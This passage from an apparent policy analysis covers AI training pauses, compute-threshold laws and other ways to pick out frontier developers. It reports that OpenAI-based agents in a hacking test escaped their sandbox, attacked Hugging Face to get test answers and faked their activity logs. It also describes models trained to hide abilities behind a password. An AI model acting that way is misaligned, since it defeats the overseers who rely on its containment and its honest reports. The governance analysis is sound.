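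Prohibition in the United States was a possible test of the overhang argument because industry kept improving between 1920 and 1933, while alcohol production was illegal. Heninger couldn't find comparable production costs from before and after. People drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

Heninger concluded that overhang is possible but shouldn't be the default expectation. He suggested three reasons it is rare: governments seldom lift bans completely, investors and skilled workers leave a banned field, and demand for the field's inputs falls. For example, scientists halted all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974. A year later they replaced the halt with strict guidelines, some of which they relaxed only gradually.

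The several hundred graphs include fewer tests of the argument than their number suggests, because only a pause that had an outside cause and later ended can test it. If overhang is rare because governments keep their bans, its rarity is also weak evidence about what would happen if a government suddenly lifted one. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog added that most technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, while AI may depend mainly on compute, which could keep getting cheaper during a pause. Heninger's search is a good reason to doubt that a jump is certain, but it can't be used to estimate the chance of one in AI.

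### The pauses of 2026

Pauses in frontier training began in 2026, though they were short. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and that the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week halt to training that prepares models for release, and a hold until 28 August on the company's largest planned run.

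On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company was delaying training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security. The National reported that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei also asked Congress to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model to train its successors.

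At fivefold annual growth, a two-week pause leaves a gap of about 6 per cent in training compute, a six-week pause 20 per cent, and a 90-day wait nearly 50 per cent. By Kaplan's formula, 20 per cent more compute lowers a model's error by about 1 per cent. Nobody could distinguish a jump that small from the usual differences between models. The companies also kept serving customers, and their rivals remained free to train. These episodes show that a company can stop for a few weeks without causing an obvious jump, but we can't infer from them what would follow a two-year freeze across the industry.

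### Moving compute to other uses

A pause on training needn't leave chips idle. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, lists as its first option a temporary ban on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. The group sees this as a stopgap until better rules allow training to resume. If companies kept adding chips during the ban, they could use the entire larger stock for research when it ended.

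Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to verify a partial shift:

1. Companies log every job that uses their chips, with its user, time and purpose.
2. They classify each job by whether it could improve capabilities, and estimate how much compute stands idle.
3. They publish the totals, for example every two weeks.
4. An outside auditor checks the figures.

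In one example, a limit on capabilities research cuts its share of a company's compute from 66 to 20 per cent, a 3.3-fold reduction, while serving customers takes 51 per cent. If the company's total compute still grows fivefold a year, research compute returns to its old level in about nine months and keeps growing. Lifting the limit would then cause a 3.3-fold jump in research compute, however long the limit had lasted. By contrast, lifting a complete freeze would cause a fivefold jump after one year and a 125-fold jump after three.

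This advantage depends on companies classifying their research honestly, since they could label capabilities research as something else. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that their basic method couldn't withstand determined cheating, but they argue that further checks could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

### How accumulating chips could break an agreement

The overhang argument usually concerns what happens after a pause ends. Gan shows how the same build-up of chips could cause trouble during one. He models two countries that agree to stop improving AI for 36 months while continuing safety research, and asks how long each could trust the other not to resume in secret. His main example rests on these assumptions:

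- Compute doubles every six months throughout the pause.
- One country is six months behind. It would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start, because it learns much of what it knows from the leader.
- The country behind would always have 12 months to respond if the leader cheated.
- Each country values a mutual pause at 2.5, a race at 1.0 and successful cheating at 3.2.
- Each pays 27 units for every unit of monitoring.

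Let *m* now stand for the amount of monitoring, measured as the average number of times per month that inspectors would detect an ongoing breach, and let *w* be the number of months the other side has to respond. The chance of missing a breach until it is too late is

$$e^{-mw}$$

A country that is caught in time ends up in a race. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

$$1.0\,(1 - e^{-mw}) + 3.2\,e^{-mw} \le 2.5$$

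which requires *mw* to be at least 0.383. Neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring, the amount it gains by pausing instead of racing, so *m* can't exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Dividing 0.383 by 0.056 gives a minimum response time of about 6.9 months.

Because chips accumulate, a country that cheats later catches up sooner. In the model, the time it needs falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. It passes the 6.9-month minimum in month 18.9, and the two sides can no longer sustain the agreement on these terms. Other inputs move that date:

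| Change to the example | Last month the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both sides do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The country behind has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Gan chose the values and the monitoring cost himself, and he warns that the dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. When he used the much higher risks from the rest of his model, the agreement could hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. His qualitative finding is more robust. If compute grows while capabilities stay frozen, inspectors have less and less time to catch a breach, even though neither country has visibly advanced.

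The same equations can be used to estimate how much of a pause's delay would remain in the end. Gan considers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. After a two-year pause at the start of that period, the leader would need only about six and a half months to complete it. It would finish about a year later than it would have without the pause, so about half the delay would remain.

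Gan also finds that a successful two-year mutual pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 7 per cent. This doesn't answer the overhang argument, because in his equations a faster advance adds danger only by leaving less time for safety research. The result also assumes that the first country to finish makes the other's AI safe. Without that assumption, the pause cuts the chance only from 99 to 79 per cent.

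### When the argument holds

The hardware-overhang argument is strongest against a pause that binds every developer near the frontier. If Anthropic alone stops for six weeks, its rivals continue, and any catch-up afterwards mostly brings it to abilities that their models already have. Anthropic loses some ground, but the pause does not cause a jump in what the best models can do. A national pause could work the same way if foreign developers were close behind.

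For a pause to create an overhang, chip production also has to continue. Heninger expected a pause to reduce demand for chips, which would shrink the overhang. That is plausible for a ban on most uses of AI, but less so for a ban on training alone, since customers would still pay to use existing models. Governments could also limit production directly. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) include production caps in their plan for a pause, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, and *We need a hardware moratorium now* calls for a moratorium on hardware itself. Export controls would slow the build-up only in the countries they target.

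Finally, the overhang argument requires the limit to end suddenly. Stein-Perlman suggests raising a ceiling gradually, or replacing it with safety audits. After the two-year freeze in the example, a regulator could allow runs four times larger at each step and require tests before the next. Anthropic once used the same fourfold interval for its full assessments. Three steps would cover the 25-fold gap. But a court could strike down the law, or a rival's advance could frighten a government into repealing it, and developers could then attempt the whole increase at once.

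## Setting a training-compute threshold in law

A law on dangerous AI models has to define them in a way that companies and officials can check, preferably before anyone trains one. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to stop people misusing a released model, and that the abilities then spread to other developers. They wanted rules that applied from the development stage, and suggested a simple definition that would cover any general-purpose model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, for example 10^26 FLOP.

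A legal threshold based on training compute makes sense if, as the scaling hypothesis suggests, new dangers appear first in the largest training runs. It also limits the rules to the few companies that can pay for such runs. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million if the chips ran as fast as Meta's did when training Llama 3.1 and each rented for $2 an hour.

California's legislature gave similar reasons for SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier models. According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), legislators wanted to track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies. They also conceded that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that the state might then need another law.

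### Where the lines are

Lawmakers have to decide where to put the line, which operations count towards it, what crossing it triggers and who may move it. The table compares four laws and bills that use a threshold:

| Law or bill | Compute line | Cost or revenue test | Main duties above the line | Who could move the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Notify the government, secure the model, share results of safety tests | Secretary of Commerce |
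| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | None | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | European Commission |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | 10^26 operations | Training cost above $100 million | Assess catastrophic risks, hire outside auditors every year, keep a way to shut the model down | A state agency |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million for most duties | Publish a safety framework and risk assessments, report critical incidents | The legislature |

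Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the European threshold but well under the American ones. The European threshold is also less rigid. A model above it is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can argue that it doesn't, and the Commission can classify models below it as systemic-risk models on other grounds. Under SB 53, a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP isn't a frontier model, regardless of its capabilities.

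In his message vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he wrote "could give the public a false sense of security" (quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. Legislators had also narrowed SB 53 by raising its revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and removing models below the compute threshold, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Newsom's stated objection therefore doesn't explain why he signed one bill and not the other. It probably mattered more that SB 53 required much less of the companies it covered.

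California's SB 53 inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, and the state later amended it to follow SB 53 more closely. It takes effect in January 2027. Illinois' SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, which goes further than California's law. A similar requirement was dropped from SB 53. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the state laws as a source for a possible federal bill, so a badly chosen definition in California could spread.

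### Which operations count

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute, since that is what scaling laws relate to performance. They add that later tuning usually takes little compute, around 1 per cent of the pre-training amount and up to about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, leaving aside one small robotics model. Companies also tune the same model many times, so if tuning counted, they would have to keep updating the total.

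California's SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. An explanatory passage in the EU AI Act also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by another model.

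Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training, 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 10^25 on generating synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only the pre-training, which is 8 × 10^25. Adding the reinforcement learning, as SB 53 requires, gives 9.5 × 10^25. The total passes 10^26 only if the synthetic data is counted as well.

If later training never exceeds 14 per cent of pre-training, leaving it out of the count affects only models with between 8.8 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP of pre-training. If developers use as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, the affected range starts at 5 × 10^25. A rule that counts only pre-training also gives developers a reason to move training into later stages. California's broader count is harder to avoid, and the extra work of recounting seems acceptable when few companies are near the threshold.

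A developer can also train a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation. Training the small model may take little compute, even though its abilities came from the large model's compute-heavy training run. New York's legislature tried to deal with this in its June 2025 bill by covering models distilled from frontier models if the distilled version cost more than $5 million in compute.

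Thresholds can also cover companies that modify someone else's model. SB 1047 would have covered some fine-tuned models as new models if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines instead set the threshold at one-third of the original model's training compute, which is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B. Few companies that adapt models would come close to that. The same guidelines treat 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, a status that brings lighter duties.

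### What crossing the line triggers

None of the four laws and bills bans training a model just because it is large. Under SB 53, a company with a frontier model but less than $500 million in revenue must publish basic facts about the model when releasing it, such as its intended uses and the languages it supports. The company must also report critical safety incidents and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risks.

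A company above the revenue line must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model. It must send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally. The compute and revenue tests determine which companies must assess the risk, but each company decides in its own framework how capable a model must be before it adds safeguards and how to respond to the results of its assessments.

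The revenue test leaves a gap for well-funded start-ups. One could raise a billion dollars, train a model above the compute threshold and have only the basic duties, because investors' money isn't revenue. SB 1047's training-cost test would have covered such a company.

### A first filter

Heim and Koessler argue for compute as a first filter partly on practical grounds. A company can estimate training compute before it starts, and measuring it is inexpensive. A cloud provider can check the figure without learning proprietary details about the model. A company that uses less compute to avoid the rule will generally end up with a less capable model, which is less of a worry. Heim and Koessler would let compute trigger some precautionary safeguards, provided companies can drop them if tests show the model doesn't need them.

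In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker (2024) says she thinks thresholds in their present form are likely to fail. She points out that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. When she wrote, no released model met the American threshold and only a handful would meet the European one. Governments were therefore regulating on the belief that larger models would bring new dangers, even though researchers had a poor record of predicting what larger models could do. Meanwhile, smaller models were already producing toxic text and leaking private data.

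She also gives examples of small models beating large ones. Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent as many parameters. These examples understate how informative compute is, because they compare models by parameters. Llama 3 8B has about a twentieth of Falcon 180B's parameters, but it was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon, so by the 6ND rule it used about a fifth of the compute. That is still much less compute, and a legal threshold set between the two would have covered only the worse model.

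Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of thresholds, which are a first filter and only have to find models worth examining. This answers her complaint about toxic text and privacy, which other laws can cover. The compute threshold in SB 53 is meant for models that might contribute to events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

It doesn't answer her complaint about the choice of number. A filter can safely catch harmless models because later tests will clear them. But if a dangerous model falls below the threshold, the duty to test it never applies. A first filter should therefore err on the low side, with light duties for the models just above it. The EU's threshold fits that reasoning better than California's, although the EU attaches heavier duties to it.

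Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically, set at a percentile of the models released each year, together with an index of several measures of risk. This threshold wouldn't go out of date as a fixed number would, but it would create a different problem as methods improve.

### How a fixed line ages

Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year. (Estimates vary widely.) After three years, a developer can match a model that once took 10^26 FLOP with

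$$\frac{10^{26}}{3^3} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

That is below even the European threshold, which the requirement falls below after about two years and one month. At the chip price used above, the cost of matching the model drops from $140 million to about $5 million, even if computing gets no cheaper. Far more companies could afford that, and many of them would have too little revenue to meet SB 53's second test.

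To keep covering models at a given level of danger, lawmakers should therefore lower the threshold over time. Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise it. Tests may show that models just above the threshold are harmless, and as computing gets cheaper, the threshold applies to more companies that have less money to spend on compliance. Society may also get better at coping with what the models can do.

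A threshold tied to the largest models rises as those models grow. Heim and Koessler put the growth of the largest training runs at about fourfold a year. If the largest run is 10^26 FLOP today, it will be 6.4 × 10^27 in three years, and a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest run will be 6.4 × 10^26. Matching today's largest model will by then take about 170 times less compute than the threshold. Regulators would keep a manageable list of the newest models but would stop tracking older abilities as they came to require less compute. That is reasonable if today's models turn out to be safe or if society has adapted to them, but it would be a mistake if one of them could help someone make a biological weapon.

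### How many models cross

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast how many models would exceed training-compute thresholds. Their 90 per cent confidence intervals for the end of 2028 were 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26. They also expected the number of new models above each fixed threshold to rise every year. For a threshold set at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, their median forecast was a steady 14 to 16 models a year.

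Estimates differ on how many models already exceed 10^26 operations. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that outside analysts put only a few models above that threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* claims that no current model meets it and that it is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. The claim about orders of magnitude can't be right, since Meta had come within a factor of three of the threshold in 2024. Brookings also estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies. That is more plausible as a count of rich AI companies, but it is inconsistent with the claim that no model qualifies, because the law applies only to companies that have trained or are training a frontier model.

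A later disclosure suggests that fewer models may have crossed the threshold than the forecast implied. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, who co-founded Anthropic and co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws, said that most of the company's 2026 models had used less than 10^26 FLOP. If so, most of a leading lab's models that year were not frontier models under Californian law.

The claim is plausible. Qwen3-8B was pre-trained on 36 trillion tokens. A run on that many tokens passes 10^26 FLOP only if the model has more than about 460 billion active parameters, and mixture-of-experts models can have far fewer.

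But McCandlish didn't explain how Anthropic counted compute. A model's pre-training compute alone could be below the threshold when its total under SB 53 is above it. Companies also often release several small models for each large one, so the statement about "most" models could be true even if all of Anthropic's most capable models were over the threshold. Nobody outside the company can check this without the figures for each model, though an auditor with access to its computing records could.

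If McCandlish's figures include the most capable models, they support Hooker's side of the argument. Heim and Koessler expected better algorithms to weaken the link between compute and risk gradually, giving regulators time to adjust the threshold, but SB 53 had been in force for less than a year.

### Compute used after training

Training compute also doesn't reflect how people use a finished model. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that if developers increasingly improve results by using more inference compute, training thresholds will stop identifying the most capable systems. The same model could be much more capable for one user than for another, depending on how much each spends on inference.

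Attempting a task takes far less compute than training the model. A model with 200 billion active parameters might take 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Running it takes 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, so an attempt that uses 100 million tokens, the amount AISI allows on its simulated networks, takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. A thousand such attempts take less than 0.1 per cent of the training compute. Even if a law added them to the total, the model would stay on the same side of the threshold.

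Ord distinguishes inference compute used to run a deployed model from inference compute used during training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a problem and learns from the best ones. SB 53 counts the compute used to generate these attempts because it is part of reinforcement learning, but it doesn't count the compute a customer later uses to run the model.

Counting customers' use would also defeat the purpose of an early filter. A developer can't know before training how popular a model will be, and a million people asking for recipes could use more compute than one person planning a cyberattack. SB 53 addresses part of the problem by requiring large developers to review their risk assessments before using a frontier model extensively inside the company, as well as before releasing it. But a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP is exempt no matter how much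 inference compute it uses.

### What the Hugging Face break-in tested

The first serious test of SB 53 came in July 2026, when agents based on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack with their usual safety filters switched off. According to KQED, the agents' only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in it, moved between machines until they reached one with internet access, and attacked Hugging Face in search of the answers to their test. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack.

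OpenAI did not have to report any of this to California. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the state's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. McCandlish has said the law's 10^26 training-compute threshold excluded the incident, but KQED and Mission Local both attribute the exclusion to the law's definition of an incident.

SB 53 requires a report in four situations:

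- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Nobody reported deaths or injuries from the hack, or damage near $1 billion. The fourth situation comes closest to applying, because the agents faked parts of their activity logs. The law exempts deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out, and KQED treats OpenAI's test as exempt. That reading is open to challenge because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. Even if the exemption didn't apply, a prosecutor would have to show that the deception materially raised the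 risk of a catastrophe.

On the state's reading, then, a lower compute threshold would not have made the hack reportable. The threshold could still have been a second reason OpenAI didn't have to report it, because SB 53 only encourages companies to report incidents involving models below the threshold. If OpenAI's models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, the law would not have required it to report even a fatal accident. McCandlish's figures are for Anthropic's models, so they don't tell us how much compute OpenAI used.

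State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. SB 1047 would have imposed broader duties, including outside audits. But it also had a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations, so Wiener can be right only if at least one of the models involved was above it.

### Who may move the line

Under SB 1047, a state agency would have set the definition of a covered model by regulation. If it had not acted by January 2027, the original definition would have stayed in place until it did. An early version of SB 53 gave a similar power to the state's Attorney General, but legislators removed that power. The Department of Technology must now recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and only the legislature can make them.

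Allowing only legislators to change the threshold protects companies from a regulator suddenly extending the law to them, but it also makes the threshold slow to change. If efficiency improved threefold each year and legislators took two years to act on a recommendation, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of nine before they acted. The European Commission can amend its threshold without new legislation, although the European Parliament and member states can object.

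SB 53 also requires the department to consider whether a definition lets a company find out before training if the law applies, whether it is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Training compute does well on all three criteria, so the department has reason to keep a compute test even if it finds that 10^26 is the wrong number. California's expert report of June 2025 had recommended considering risk evaluations and how widely people use a model, in addition to its size (Jackson, 2025, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*).

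In November 2026 Newsom released recommendations that would make the duties much heavier. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing during training and before release, and be able to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours, down from 15 days, and disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. That disclosure would cover work that a threshold on a single model's training misses.

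The choice of threshold matters more when the law imposes heavier duties above it. SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish documents, so a developer that trains a model with just under 10^26 FLOP avoids some paperwork and may publish the same information anyway. If the state adds mandatory testing and shutdown powers but applies them only above the same threshold, developers will have a much stronger reason to stay below it.

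## Identifying the models and companies to regulate without compute figures

A law that selects models only by training compute will miss a dangerous model trained with little compute. Lawmakers could instead test what models can do, or consider the company's size. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal analysis, lists benchmark results, revenue, number of users, a model's uses and its parameter count as other possible measures.

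A good test would meet five conditions:

- Developers know before training whether it applies to them.
- Outsiders can check the answer.
- Companies can't easily change the answer without also reducing the danger.
- Small firms can find out cheaply that the law doesn't cover them.
- The test picks out the models or companies that pose serious risks.

Parameter count fails the last of these badly, as Hooker's examples of small models beating large ones show. The other candidates compare roughly like this:

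| Test | Known before training | Checkable | Hard to game | Cheap for small firms | Tied to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Less as methods improve |
| Dangerous-capability test | No | With access to the model | Partly | If the government pays | Yes |
| Company revenue | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Weakly |
| Research spending | Yes | With an audit | Partly | Yes | Partly |
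| Number of users | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Weakly |
| Score relative to the best model | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Training on a regulated model's outputs | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |

### Testing what a model can do

The European Commission can designate a model below the EU AI Act's compute threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It must take account of the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

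- the number of parameters
- the size or quality of the training data
- training compute, or a substitute such as the cost, length or energy use of the training run
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmark results, including how well the model learns new tasks, how independently it works and what tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access
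- the number of registered end-users.

The Commission could use these criteria to designate a small, cheaply trained model that did well in tests. But Annex XIII sets no weights or threshold for the criteria, and three of the seven still measure size. A developer therefore can't work out in advance whether the Commission will designate its model. Once designated, the developer must wait six months before it can ask for a reassessment.

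President Trump chose a narrower test in Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave three departments 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials. Because the process tests only cyber capabilities, it could miss a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon.

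The order does not require the NSA to publish its standard, though officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers. Keeping the standard secret makes it harder for a company to train a model to the test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a model was designated correctly. The scheme is voluntary. Developers can ask the government about a model they are still working on, and they can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing.

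If designation brought heavy obligations, some developers would have a reason to make their models look weak. A developer could train a model to fail hacking tasks unless the prompt contained a password. Volkswagen similarly programmed its diesel cars to reduce emissions when they detected a test. A model might also hide an ability without its developer's help. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs during the Hugging Face break-in, so testers can't assume that a model will cooperate.

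Testers can make this harder by fine-tuning the model on sample tasks, which can bring back a suppressed skill. They can also compare its results with the scores the company advertises to customers. A model that writes excellent software but can't find a simple security flaw would deserve a closer look.

Running the tests costs little compared with training a model. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, one of AISI's 100-million-token attempts on a simulated network costs $500, and twenty cost $10,000. Designing realistic tests and hiring experts cost much more. A government can spread that expense over every model it examines, but a small company paying for its own tests can't.

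A bigger drawback of capability tests is that they require at least a partly trained model, so regulators can't use them to decide which companies must guard against model theft from the start of training. Testing halfway through a run gives some warning, but the model may gain further abilities before the run ends.

### Regulating the company

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that the characteristics of a developer, not those of its models, should determine whether frontier rules apply. For example, the rules could apply based on a developer's annual spending on AI research and development or on compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep some rules on particular models and uses, but rely on them less.

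Regulating companies by their annual spending suits risks that aren't specific to one model. A company's security, its use of unreleased models and its treatment of employees who report problems affect everything it develops. A company also knows its previous year's spending before it starts a training run, and it can't escape the rules by making its next model slightly smaller.

A test based on how much a company spends still depends on a loose version of the scaling hypothesis, because it assumes that the biggest spenders will reach dangerous abilities first. But that spending pays for researchers, experiments and inference compute as well as training compute, so the test could still work if training compute became a poor guide to capability, as long as small companies didn't overtake the big spenders.

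Companies could try to avoid such a test by splitting into smaller firms or by classifying research as something else. In a draft statute, Ball tries to prevent this by treating companies as affiliates if one controls at least 25 per cent of the other's voting interests, and by defining research spending according to standard US accounting rules. Auditors could check these figures, though they would still have to decide how much of a large company's research counts as AI.

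Revenue is simpler to measure but is a weaker indicator of what a company is developing. California's SB 53 uses gross revenue from the previous calendar year, including that of affiliates, according to the text on Counsel Stack. Most of the law's duties therefore don't apply to well-funded start-ups without sales.

Members of Congress ran into this problem in 2026. A discussion draft published in June required even ordinary "frontier developers" to have a minimum gross revenue, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. A rich laboratory with no revenue could therefore have trained a frontier model without any duties. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, the bill that followed in July, the FRONTIER Act, has three tiers:

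| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Publish transparency reports and report incidents |
| Large developer | $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | The above, plus a safety framework, an annual audit and registration |
| Very large developer | The same measures at $5 billion and $10 billion | The above, plus continuing assessment by an independent organisation |

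About five companies would be in the top tier. *The FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026) would require the organisations that assess them to have a licence. The bottom tier has no revenue test, so a rich laboratory without customers would now have at least the basic duties.

A small company with an efficient method could still escape both kinds of test. If three years of improvements in methods cut the cost of matching a $140 million model to $5 million, a start-up could do ten such training runs for $50 million, a twentieth of $1 billion.

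### Anthropic's mixed test and Sacks's objection

In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed a test that combines compute with company size. A developer would have to meet both conditions:

- It develops models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The size condition excludes universities and most start-ups. The compute condition excludes large companies that spend heavily on AI but don't train large models, such as a self-driving car maker that uses only small ones. Developers that met both conditions would have to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results, work with independent evaluators and report serious incidents.

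Anthropic says the test would cover models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, but neither of the test's conditions measures capability. The company acknowledges that dangerous models may come to need less compute, and says a capability threshold may make sense if that happens. It also wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year.

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic said the bill represented the framework's proposals, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The next day David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, asked in a post on X whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier and said the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks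 Warns* (2026).

Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Dario Amodei called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks argued the threshold was about 100 times below the compute used for leading models, and that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* quotes his warning that a start-up that fine-tuned an open model above the threshold would presumably take on all the same duties.

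He makes a good case against using a 10^25 threshold alone. At the chip price used to calculate the $140 million figure, a training run of that size costs about $14 million, which many start-ups can afford. But the framework's size condition would exempt those start-ups, whether they trained a model themselves or fine-tuned someone else's. A bank or retailer that spent over $1 billion a year on AI research is a harder case, because it might count as the developer of an open model it had fine-tuned.

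The same answer works for the bill only if its text includes the size condition. The law firm Baker Botts attributes that condition to the framework in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) and doesn't say whether the bill repeats it. Even with the condition, Sacks's word "eventually" is partly justified. A start-up that earns $50 million from AI and doubles its revenue every year passes $500 million in a little over three years, although by then it can afford to comply.

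Moving the threshold to 10^27 FLOP, the level Sacks associates with leading models, could exclude most of a leading lab's models. Sam McCandlish says most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. The threshold might still cover the company's largest models.

Anthropic's main public defence of the bill did not address the compute threshold. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, answered four criticisms, mostly from safety advocates, who thought the bill was too weak. The criticisms concerned the overriding of state laws, the power to block models, the level of harm that counts as catastrophic, and the lessons of that summer's incidents. Mowshowitz quotes the defence at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

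Under the bill, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe. The minimum level of harm would be the same as in California's SB 53. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would also override some state laws on AI safety. Ramakrishnan called it "astonishingly bad", and Cimino promised to revise the section on state laws.

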